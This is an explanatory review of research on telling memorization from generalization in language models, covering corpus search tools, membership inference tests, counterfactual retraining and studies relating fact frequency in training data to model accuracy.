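# Telling memorization from generalization in language models when the training data is unknown

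## What it means for a model to recall an answer rather than work it out

A language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question. It may answer correctly because the answer was in its training text, or because it learned a method that also works on cases the text never covered. Memorization is behaviour that depends on the training data having included a particular text, or particular texts that state the same thing. Generalization is correct behaviour on a case whose answer was not in the training text. The difference affects how far people can trust a model with new questions, and whether it will reproduce private or copyrighted material.

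*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" as its running example. A large model will very likely answer Florence. Nobody can derive a poet's birthplace from first principles, so a reliable answer has to come from text somehow.

One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. This holds exactly when n divides 24, which has seven divisors above 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24), so the answer is 7. A model could in principle work this out without having seen the problem. But in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question word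 for word, then a complete chain of reasoning, then the answer 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued the same opening into a different, multiple-choice question about divisors.

Qwen's completion is hard to explain unless the problem was in its training text. Even so, Qwen may have worked out the 7 rather than recalled it, just as a student who knows an exam question by heart may still work out the answer.

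### How training leads to an answer

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models behind today's chatbots take a sequence of tokens and assign a probability to every token that could come next. After "Dante was born in", a well-trained model gives "Florence" a high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. For a longer continuation *s*, made up of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and following a prompt *p*, the probabilities multiply:

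$$P(s_1 \mid p) \times P(s_2 \mid p, s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_k \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If a model gives a long passage a high joint probability, it predicts nearly every token in the passage well. Many tests for memorization start from this joint probability.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. They repeatedly adjust its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, typically prompts paired with good responses. A round of reinforcement learning from human ratings often follows. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of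 memorization in large models, points out that the fine-tuning data may include public task datasets, so a model can be trained on an answer at more than one stage.

The training stage also affects test results. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models were much less accurate on the same mathematics problems when the problems were wrapped in the official chat format, which is not used in pretraining. A model that fails to produce an answer under one prompt may produce it under another.

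Training does not distinguish between recalling an answer and working it out. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that an objective which rewards high probability on the training data does not specify what a model should do on other data. A model that perfectly reproduced its whole training set would, in a narrow sense, have met this objective. Real models reproduce some passages of their training text verbatim, and they also solve tasks for which they had few or no examples.

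### Several routes to Florence

The most literal kind of recall is reproducing training text word for word. A prompt repeats the start of a training sentence, and the model continues it as the sentence did. Recall of a fact is looser, because the training text can word the fact in many ways and the model can give it in answer to many more wordings. To test for this, researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Dante, born in, Florence) and turn it into a sentence with a gap. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of such tests, lists "Dante was born in ___" as an item in one of the standard collections. Another collection varies the wording, using both "was born" and "is native to" for Turing, to check that the answer doesn't depend on one phrase.

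A model can also pass such a test on phrase statistics alone. If "Dante" and "Florence" turn up together often enough, a model could answer Florence while ignoring the word "born". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, illustrate the danger with Barack Obama, whose name occurs most often with Chicago, which is not where he was born. They compared three shortcuts, each of which should fail in its own way:

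- A model that has stored one exact sentence is likely to fail when someone rephrases it.
- A model that goes by the word most common after "was born in" will give the same city whoever the subject is.
- A model that goes by the place most common near "Obama" will give the same city whatever the question about him.

They found significant effects of these shortcuts across 32 models, though these were models of an older type that fill in blanks.

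*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) defines distributional memorization as the correlation between a model's output probabilities and the frequencies of matching phrases in its pretraining corpus. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, and there was no significant effect for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This fits the intuition that factual questions require recall while mathematics requires a method. However, most of the models tested were from the Pythia family, which solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the result provides little evidence about models that can solve them.

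A model can also reach a right answer without recalling it. It may infer where a student studies from one document that names the student's supervisor and another that names the supervisor's university. It may also guess, as in Elazar and colleagues' example of a model that gives Rome as Enrico Fermi's birthplace because the name sounds Italian. They consider such a guess sensible when the training text lacks the fact, and a sign of failure when the text contains it. Hartmann and colleagues add that a model may make up an answer that happens to be right, and conclude that a correct response to a factual question doesn't reveal which of these processes produced it.

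Models also learn methods from text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents tended to show how to do that type of calculation, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of that type. The mathematical tasks were simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and the influence scores are approximations. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if a model had learned to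 count divisors from textbooks and then applied the method to 24.

### Whether the answer would survive without the text

The counterfactual question behind all these cases is whether the same kind of model would still give the answer if the developers had trained it on the same corpus with a certain text left out.

How much a model's answer depends on its training data varies with which texts are removed. Without one encyclopedia article on Dante, a model asked where he was born would almost certainly still answer Florence, since many other pages state it. Without every text that states it, the model would probably fail or guess a large Italian city. For facts, Hartmann and colleagues suggest removing every occurrence. If the model then loses the answer, they count it as memorized, and if the model keeps the answer, they count it as reasoned. But a model could also keep the answer by guessing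 well, so keeping it is stronger evidence against memorization than for reasoning.

The counterfactual also helps avoid mistaking a predictable continuation for a recalled one. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence is in the corpus, the model might well have produced "John Doe" anyway, because it is such a common placeholder. When they retrained small models to test such sequences, they removed only the exact pairing of opening and continuation. To test "I live in the" followed by "United States of America", for instance, they would leave every other mention of the country in place, because they wanted to measure the effect of the sequence and not of the name.

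*TRAP* (2026) explains why comparing models trained with and without a text isolates the effect of that text. Both groups train on the same kind of data, so whatever a model would learn about the text from everything else cancels out. The difference between the groups, averaged over many training runs, is called counterfactual memorization. Measuring it takes a lot of compute because it requires so many runs.

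Making the question precise also requires separating two versions of it that researchers often conflate. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again from asking how a particular example affected a particular finished model. The answers can differ because data that comes late in training has more influence.

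Such a comparison measures how much a text contributes to a model's accuracy. If models trained with the text answer correctly in 90% of runs and models trained without it in 60%, the text accounts for 30 percentage points and the other 60 come from something else. Mixed cases like this are probably common. Even word-for-word recall seems to rely partly on general ability with language. Biderman and colleagues note that when a model appears to have memorized a text after a single exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a frequent pattern.

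Recall and method can also conflict. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how models often give the original answer to a famous brainteaser even after researchers have changed it so that the solution is trivial. A memorized pattern is clearly overriding the question, but the same model may handle unfamiliar problems well, since the failure can be limited to puzzles that resemble the famous one. Asking how much memorization and generalization each contribute to a given answer is therefore usually better than asking which of the two the model does.

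### Why publishing the data would not be enough

It is hard to tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, both because the training data of most large models is unknown and because that of nearly all of them is uncontrolled.

Kandpal and colleagues wanted to relate the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a question to the number of training documents about it. GPT-3's training corpus was not public, so they counted documents in a public collection of web pages and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. They put the results in an appendix, with a warning about the sources of error.

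Publishing the training data would show how often each fact appears, but those frequencies would still not have been assigned at random. In a controlled experiment, a researcher would randomly choose which facts appear ten times in the corpus and which appear ten thousand times. On the web, a famous person's birthplace appears more often than an obscure person's, in more wordings, and alongside more related facts that make it easier to guess. An old mathematics problem has had years to spread through forums and solution sites, and may also be of a standard, easier type. Fame, age and difficulty are therefore possible confounders, meaning that they can influence both how often a text appears and whether the model answers correctly. They can make the two correlate even if frequency has no effect on correctness.

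Machine learning researchers usually set test cases aside before training to keep a model from memorizing the answers. Ruis and colleagues observe that this separation is no longer practical with trillions of tokens of training text.

Wang and colleagues faced the confounding problem with a fully public corpus. Accuracy rose with the number of matching phrases on all four kinds of task they tried, provided the model was large enough. This could mean that the models memorized more, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally mean that more relevant text had taught the models a better general method. In translation, performance rose with phrase counts while distributional memorization stayed insignificant, which favours the second explanation for that task.

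Statistical adjustment can help with confounders that someone has thought of and measured. If fame is the worry, one compares only questions about equally famous people, looks at how accuracy varies with frequency inside each group, and averages over the groups. Elazar and colleagues use the standard formula for this:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *Z* is the confounder, and *do(X)* means setting the frequency *X* by hand instead of observing it. To decide what belongs in *Z*, they drew a diagram of which factors influence which and revised it until they all agreed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that diagram.

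A few tasks, unlike recalling birthplaces, have versions that are equally difficult but differ in how often they appear online. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because forum users hide spoilers and puzzle solutions with it. A shift of 12 is no harder but much rarer. If a model does much better at 13 than at 12, frequency explains the gap better than difficulty does.

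### Three levels of access

How much of this an outside researcher can do depends on what the developer has released. Open-data models have public weights and a public pretraining corpus. Examples are Pythia, trained on the Pile (about 207 billion tokens), and OLMo, trained on Dolma (3 trillion tokens). Researchers can search the corpus for a sentence, count its variants, and in principle retrain the model without it, although they did not control what went into the original training data.

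Many other models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, count as closed-data models even though their weights are open. Anyone with the hardware can compute the exact probability such a model assigns to any text, inspect its internal activity or train it further. But nobody outside the company can look up whether the problem about 2^24 was in the corpus. Wu and colleagues had to infer it from the way the model finished the question.

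With the least access, a researcher can only send queries and read the replies, often without token probabilities. The results then depend on the wording of the prompt and on how tokens are chosen from the probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues warn that such tests underestimate memorization because they find only what known prompting methods can extract. A model that doesn't complete the sentence about Dante may still have it stored.

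## Finding out what was in the training data

When a model's pretraining data is public, researchers can search it. When it isn't, they search a similar public corpus or try to infer from the model itself what the data contained.

### Searching an open corpus

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools use an index built once. Infini-gram, released in 2024, uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. All the positions where "Dante was born in Florence" begins sit together in this list, just as all the words starting with "flor" sit together in a dictionary. A computer can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then calculate the number of occurrences from their places in the list.

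What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), another set of tools from 2024, covers the Pile, Dolma and other corpora. It can also count the documents that contain both of two terms, such as "Dante" and "Florence". OLMoTrace, released in 2025 for the OLMo models, finds long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

Counting documents is slightly inaccurate because developers cut long documents into fixed-length sequences before training, so two names at opposite ends of a long document may never appear in the same sequence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that counts within sequences. The tool took about a day on 900 processors to search 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms. WIMBD's document counts were very close to the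 tool's, though slightly higher, so document counts are probably good enough for most purposes.

A bigger problem is that all of these tools find exact copies of a sentence but can miss near-duplicates, which are texts that differ only in small details. For example, infini-gram distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, and one site may write 2^24 where another writes 2**24. To find a near-duplicate, researchers have to search for shorter pieces of the text.

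Whether a search detects copied text depends on the length of the word runs it looks for. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents absent from the training data of OLMo 2 1B, so they searched 8.3 tebibytes of it for any shared run of 40 words or more. If someone had copied a document and changed every thirtieth word, this search would find nothing. A search for seven-word runs would still match about three quarters of the document (23 of every 30 runs). But short runs also match documents that were never in the corpus. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how many of the seven-word runs in documents held out from the Pile's training set also occurred in that set. The average was over 30% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub.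 An overlap of 30% therefore suggests copying only if similar held-out documents overlap much less.

Searching for exact strings misses paraphrases. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that articles also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and adding the nicknames brings in pages about the city of Buffalo. *LMEnt* instead labels the mentions of each person, place or organisation in English Wikipedia, including many pronouns, with an identifier and searches for that. For 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, this found more correct passages than string searches resembling infini-gram and WIMBD. Another language model judged at least 97% of the passages it found to be correct. For a string search with a list of aliases, the figure was as low as 27%.

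Labelling 3.6 billion tokens this way took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At that rate, the same processors would need more than eleven years to label the 3 trillion tokens of Dolma.

Translations are even harder to find. "Dante nacque a Firenze" shares only the word "Dante" with the English sentence. Identifiers could help in principle, because Florence and Firenze would have the same one. However, Kandpal and colleagues labelled only the English part of ROOTS, the multilingual corpus used to train the BLOOM models, and did not study whether the models use facts stated in other languages.

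### Why finding no match proves little

For each trivia question, Kandpal and colleagues computed the relevant document count, which is the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero because they thought the zero probably came from a labelling error.

The count can also be too high. In a check of one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

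A search can also miss an answer because it may be in fine-tuning data that the index doesn't cover, or because the model may have combined two documents, neither of which states it. Banaei and colleagues searched all 13 components of the data from two training stages but warn that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

Someone who wants to claim that an answer was absent from the training data should therefore search in stages, reading a sample of the hits each time. They should search first for the exact sentence, then for short runs of words from it, and then for documents that mention both names, under all their aliases and in the main languages of the corpus. Even then, they can claim only that the answer doesn't appear in any of the forms they searched for.

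### Using a public corpus as a stand-in

When the training corpus is closed, researchers can count relevant documents in a public one instead. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also compared relevant document counts across five public corpora to find out whether more varied data would help models with rare facts. The table shows the rank correlations between corpora. A value of 1 would mean that the trivia questions fall in exactly the same order in both corpora, from least to most covered.

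| | ROOTS (English part) | Pile | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| OpenWebText | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |
| C4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | | |
| Pile | 0.97 | | | |

These correlations are high for corpora that different groups collected in different ways. If a closed corpus is mostly public web text, the frequency ranking of facts should be fairly similar in a public corpus.

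But a rank correlation doesn't measure absolute numbers. If one corpus had exactly ten times as many documents as another for every question, the correlation would still be 1. It is also an average over thousands of questions, so it is little help in deciding whether one forum page was in the data.

The bigger gap is the data developers add from other sources. They may license books and news archives, generate synthetic text with another model, or write questions and answers for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. A developer who pays for ten thousand worked solutions to competition problems makes those problems common in the training data without changing how common they are on the web. So a stand-in corpus is reasonable for comparing large groups of facts, but it can't show that something was missing from a closed corpus.

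Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, avoid the problem by studying only open-data models, two from the OLMo family and two from the Pythia family. Using the infini-gram index, they counted how often each seven-token sequence in a test question occurred in the corpus. They scored each sequence from 1 to 10 by how its count ranked among all the counts, then averaged the scores to get the question's popularity. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the more and less popular halves of the questions. Relying on real counts limited the findings to four models with at most 7 billion weights. Ruzzetti and colleagues expect the findings to be hard to check on more models because few developers release both weights and data.

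### Estimating frequencies from the model's own representations

Merullo and colleagues found a way to estimate frequencies that requires open weights but not open data. As a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, a vector. To complete "John Lennon is a lead singer of", it passes the vector for John Lennon through many layers of computation and arrives at a vector that yields "The Beatles". For some relations, a single simple formula approximates all of those layers for nearly every subject:

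$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here *s* is the vector for the subject and *o* is the vector that yields the answer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for the whole relation, and Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples. One of their measures of how well the formula worked, causality, is how often they could use it to edit the subject's vector and get a different answer of their choosing, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar rather than the trumpet.

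In the OLMo models, causality was higher for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often in training (a correlation of 0.82). In OLMo-7B, causality was consistently close to perfect when they appeared together more than roughly 1,000 times on average.

This suggested that a term's frequency in the training data could be estimated from the formula's quality. A statistical model was fitted to OLMo-7B, where the counts were known, and then applied to GPT-J as if its training corpus, the Pile, were not public. Its estimates of how often an answer term such as "The Beatles" occurred were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time. Estimates based on answer probabilities and accuracy were that close 42% of the time, and always guessing the average was that close 31% of the time. The method did less well when fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo, at 49% against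 41% for both alternatives.

An error of a factor of ten either way is large, and single estimates can be much worse. The estimate for Princess Diana was 5,826 occurrences when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. To tell whether a model could have read a fact, one would want to know how often its subject and answer occur together, but the paper describes its estimates of that count as barely better than guessing the average. The method might reveal that a developer used a lot of text on some topic, but it can't identify a document.

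### Membership inference, step by step

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it as a privacy risk for classifiers, using hospital discharge records among other data. Researchers still call the tests "attacks".

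The usual starting point is the loss of a text *x* with *n* tokens, which is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have an average loss of 0.34. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is on average more likely to be a member of the training set, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains. The simplest attack labels every text with a loss below a chosen threshold as a member.

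Unfortunately, loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A standard copyright notice has a low loss whether or not that copy was in the training data. Duan and colleagues describe several corrections for this:

- Subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, assigns to the same text.
- Divide the loss by the size of the text after compression, since predictable text compresses well.
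- Compare the loss with that of slightly altered copies of the text.
- Average over only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and ignore the rest. This is Min-K% Prob.

The idea behind Min-K% Prob is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities under the model, such as an odd name, and that training on the text would have raised those probabilities. Suppose every token in one ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, while another sentence has eight tokens at 0.9 and two at 0.05. Their average losses are almost the same (0.69 and 0.68). With *k* set to 20, the score is the average loss on only the least probable 20% of tokens, which is 0.69 for the first sentence and 3.00 for the second. The second sentence therefore looks much more like text that was not in the training data.

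To choose the threshold, researchers need non-member controls, which are texts known to be absent from the training data and similar to the text under test. If 1% of the controls are classified as members, the false-positive rate is about 1%. Papers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

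All of these scores require token probabilities. If a company returns only text, researchers must rely on dates and on corpora that stand in for the training data. A text written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, although an earlier text with the same content might have been.

### Why the early successes did not hold up

Some early attacks on language models reported AUCs above 0.7. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. This guarantees that the labels are right, but the two groups also differ in date, so an attack can succeed by detecting mentions of recent events.

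Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, then tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Apart from GitHub code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text, where 0.5 is chance. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% Prob scored 0.517 with the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onwards, the score on the same model rose to 0.719. Choosing non-members that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data had a similar effect, raising the plain loss attack's score on medical papers from 0.506 to 0.780.

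*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) made the same point without a language model, by training simple classifiers to separate members from non-members using only the texts. On WikiMIA, a classifier that looked at which words a text contained caught 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack anyone had proposed did on that test set. This figure comes from *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced a cleaner test. It compares the texts used just before a given training step with those used just after it. Because developers shuffle the data before training, the two groups should differ only in whether the model at that step has trained on them. Classifiers that saw only the texts scored about chance on this split, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, and none of six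 published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights did significantly better than chance.

This is strong evidence against those attacks, but a better attack might still work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument that would apply to better attacks too. An author trying to convince a court, for example, has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had *not* trained on the text. That requires knowing how models trained without the text behave. Outsiders can't produce such models because they don't know the rest of the training set and can't afford to retrain. They can use other texts as controls, but then the error rate is only as reliable as the match between those texts and the author's.

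"Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data" lists three kinds of sound proof: membership inference on specially planted text, watermarks in the training data, and getting the model to output the data itself. Planted text works because the author controls what it is compared with. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it on a web page. A model that was not trained on that page has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the hidden string the lowest loss. But the author has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, so the method can't be used on text that has already been published.

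### Stronger attacks and a randomised test

The best-founded attacks train their own reference models. In its full form, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) trains some models with the text and some without, then checks which group's losses on the text are closer to the target model's. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled LiRA to models with up to 1 billion weights. The attack worked, so pretraining does leave a detectable trace, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

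Banaei and colleagues directly measured how large a trace a document leaves in a model trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI has published the order of OLMo 2 1B's training data, so the team could repeat a late training stage of 50 billion tokens. In their repeat, they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, choosing by coin flip. They compared their model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data apart from the swaps.

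The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and was inserted once. The inserted document's probability rose by more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect was only about 2% per token and varied a lot between documents. Even with the near-identical comparison model, which no real investigator would have, the AUC was 0.767 and the attack caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1 in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that rate would be false alarms. Min-K% Prob, which uses no reference model, had an AUC of 0.527.

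Some documents were easier to detect. The attack detected 79% of documents that had eight copies, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. It detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when the threshold was set for those posts alone. Detecting the use of a whole collection was also easier. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

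That last result depends heavily on the matching. The run included many arXiv papers, and the model also got better at predicting arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out, by almost twice as much as the effect of including a particular paper. An investigator who compared a publisher's articles with unrelated controls could easily mistake the effect of training on similar articles for the effect of training on the publisher's own. Collecting more of the publisher's articles wouldn't fix this.

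What should count as a member is also debatable. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a paraphrased member may keep the sensitive information but no longer match the original. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training texts with a random one, the attacks almost always classed the texts as non-members, although nearly all of their content was in the training data.

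This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a model recalled an answer. Ruzzetti and colleagues tried to predict which test questions their four models would get right, using membership scores and the models' ability to complete the questions word for word. The predictions were about as good as always guessing the more common outcome.

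## Measuring how far the recall of facts depends on their frequency

If models recall facts from their training text, they should do better on facts that the text states more often. Kandpal and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of this, comparing models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. Later researchers tracked facts through training, inserted invented facts into the training data, and tried to separate the effect of frequency from that of fame and other correlated factors.

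### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches them to entries in a knowledge base. It matches "Dante" and "Alighieri" to the same poet, for example. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, the team then stored a list of the documents that mention it, so that they could count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

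Many questions have several accepted answers, such as Florence, City of Florence and Italy for Dante's birthplace. The team used the entity that came up most often among the accepted answers. If the question contained several names, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer, which probably inflates the counts for questions with many names. The counts are also noisy, since only about 60% of the matching documents in the manual check contained anything relevant to the question. If that share is similar for rare and common facts, the counts still put the questions in roughly the right order.

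They tested two groups of models with public training data: the BLOOM models, with 560 million to 176 billion weights, and GPT-Neo and related models, with 125 million to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At this rate, a corpus with five times as many documents on every subject would raise accuracy by about 7 points. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that collecting moderately more data would not much improve recall of rare facts.

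Model size also mattered. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Larger models also did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they tested, so the estimate is better read as a description of how shallow the trend was than as a forecast.

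A possible objection is that the models may just be more accurate on questions about famous people and places. To check this, the team also counted the documents that mention only the question's subject and those that mention only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. A model trained on many documents about Florence and many about a painter still does poorly on the painter's birthplace if the two names almost never appear together. This is fairly good evidence that accuracy depends on how often the names appear together, and not only on how often each appears.

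### Whether rare questions are just harder

Rare questions might also be harder for reasons unrelated to the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions for which five people had each marked the answer. They scored each person's answer against the other four.

People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend for models. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts, and because the Wikipedia articles about those subjects are shorter, which makes the answer easier to find.

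The comparison has a weakness, because the people could see the background text while the models had to answer from memory. It therefore shows that answers about obscure subjects are no harder to find in a text, but not that they are no harder to know or guess. Without the text, people would probably have done worse on obscure subjects too.

In a second comparison, the team put the GPT-Neo models in the same position as the people by giving the models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer. The models' accuracy then also went down as the number of relevant documents went up. So the models could understand the rare questions and extract the answers, but without the passage they lacked the information.

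Neither comparison rules out the possibility that answers about famous subjects are easier to guess. A famous poet is more likely to come from a large city, for example, and a model that knows little about the poet may name a large city anyway.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Removing the relevant documents is the most direct way to test whether they matter. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency group (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left.

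The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two were about equally bad on questions that originally had few.

Because less text remained, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed. But the shorter training affects those questions too, so the drop in accuracy combines the effect of removing the documents with the effect of training for fewer steps. They could have separated the two effects by training a third model on C4 with a random 30% of documents deleted.

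The shorter training probably explains only a small part of the drop, though. If accuracy changes by 10 points for every tenfold change in the amount of text, as it did for the largest BLOOM model, training on 30% less text would lower it by about 1.5 points.

Two other limits seem more important. First, the original model already did poorly on rare facts, so its accuracy on them could hardly fall. We would therefore expect almost any damage to the model to lower its accuracy a little on rare facts and a lot on common ones. Second, the deletion removed much more than the answers. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also deletes the pages about his exile and his political enemies. The experiment supports the claim that correct answers depend on this body of text, but not the claim that they depend on the sentences that state the answer. It also compares all of the documents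 with none of them, so it can't show what would happen if a fact had 100 documents instead of 1,000.

### Following facts through training

Developers of some open-data models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test these to see when a model starts to give a correct answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the answer as written in that language. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after 50,000 training steps, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion tokens.

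The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 41 billion training tokens, reached 0.95 after about 125 billion, and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint studied. The latter two correlations are very high, but they describe the average recall of facts at a given frequency and are much less informative about whether the model will recall one particular fact.

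Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual facts. For each language, they chose the count that best separated recalled facts from the rest, and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. The predictions' accuracy ranged from 60% (Spanish) to 84% (Greek).

For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and the predictions were right 82% of the time. Predicting success for every fact, regardless of frequency, would have been almost as accurate, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. In Arabic, nearly all of the errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count, 209 of them in total.

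Liu and colleagues argue that when a model correctly recalls a fact in Arabic that it has barely seen in Arabic, it has often learned the fact in English and transferred it. They found that the model's internal representations of the Arabic and English versions of a question were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. They found the same pattern in the other languages.

This explanation is plausible, but guessing may explain some of the cases. The surprising successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on. A model can correctly output "Asia" for a mountain based only on its Japanese-looking name. The counts are also unreliable for languages that share an alphabet, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, and searching for them doesn't show which language the text is in.

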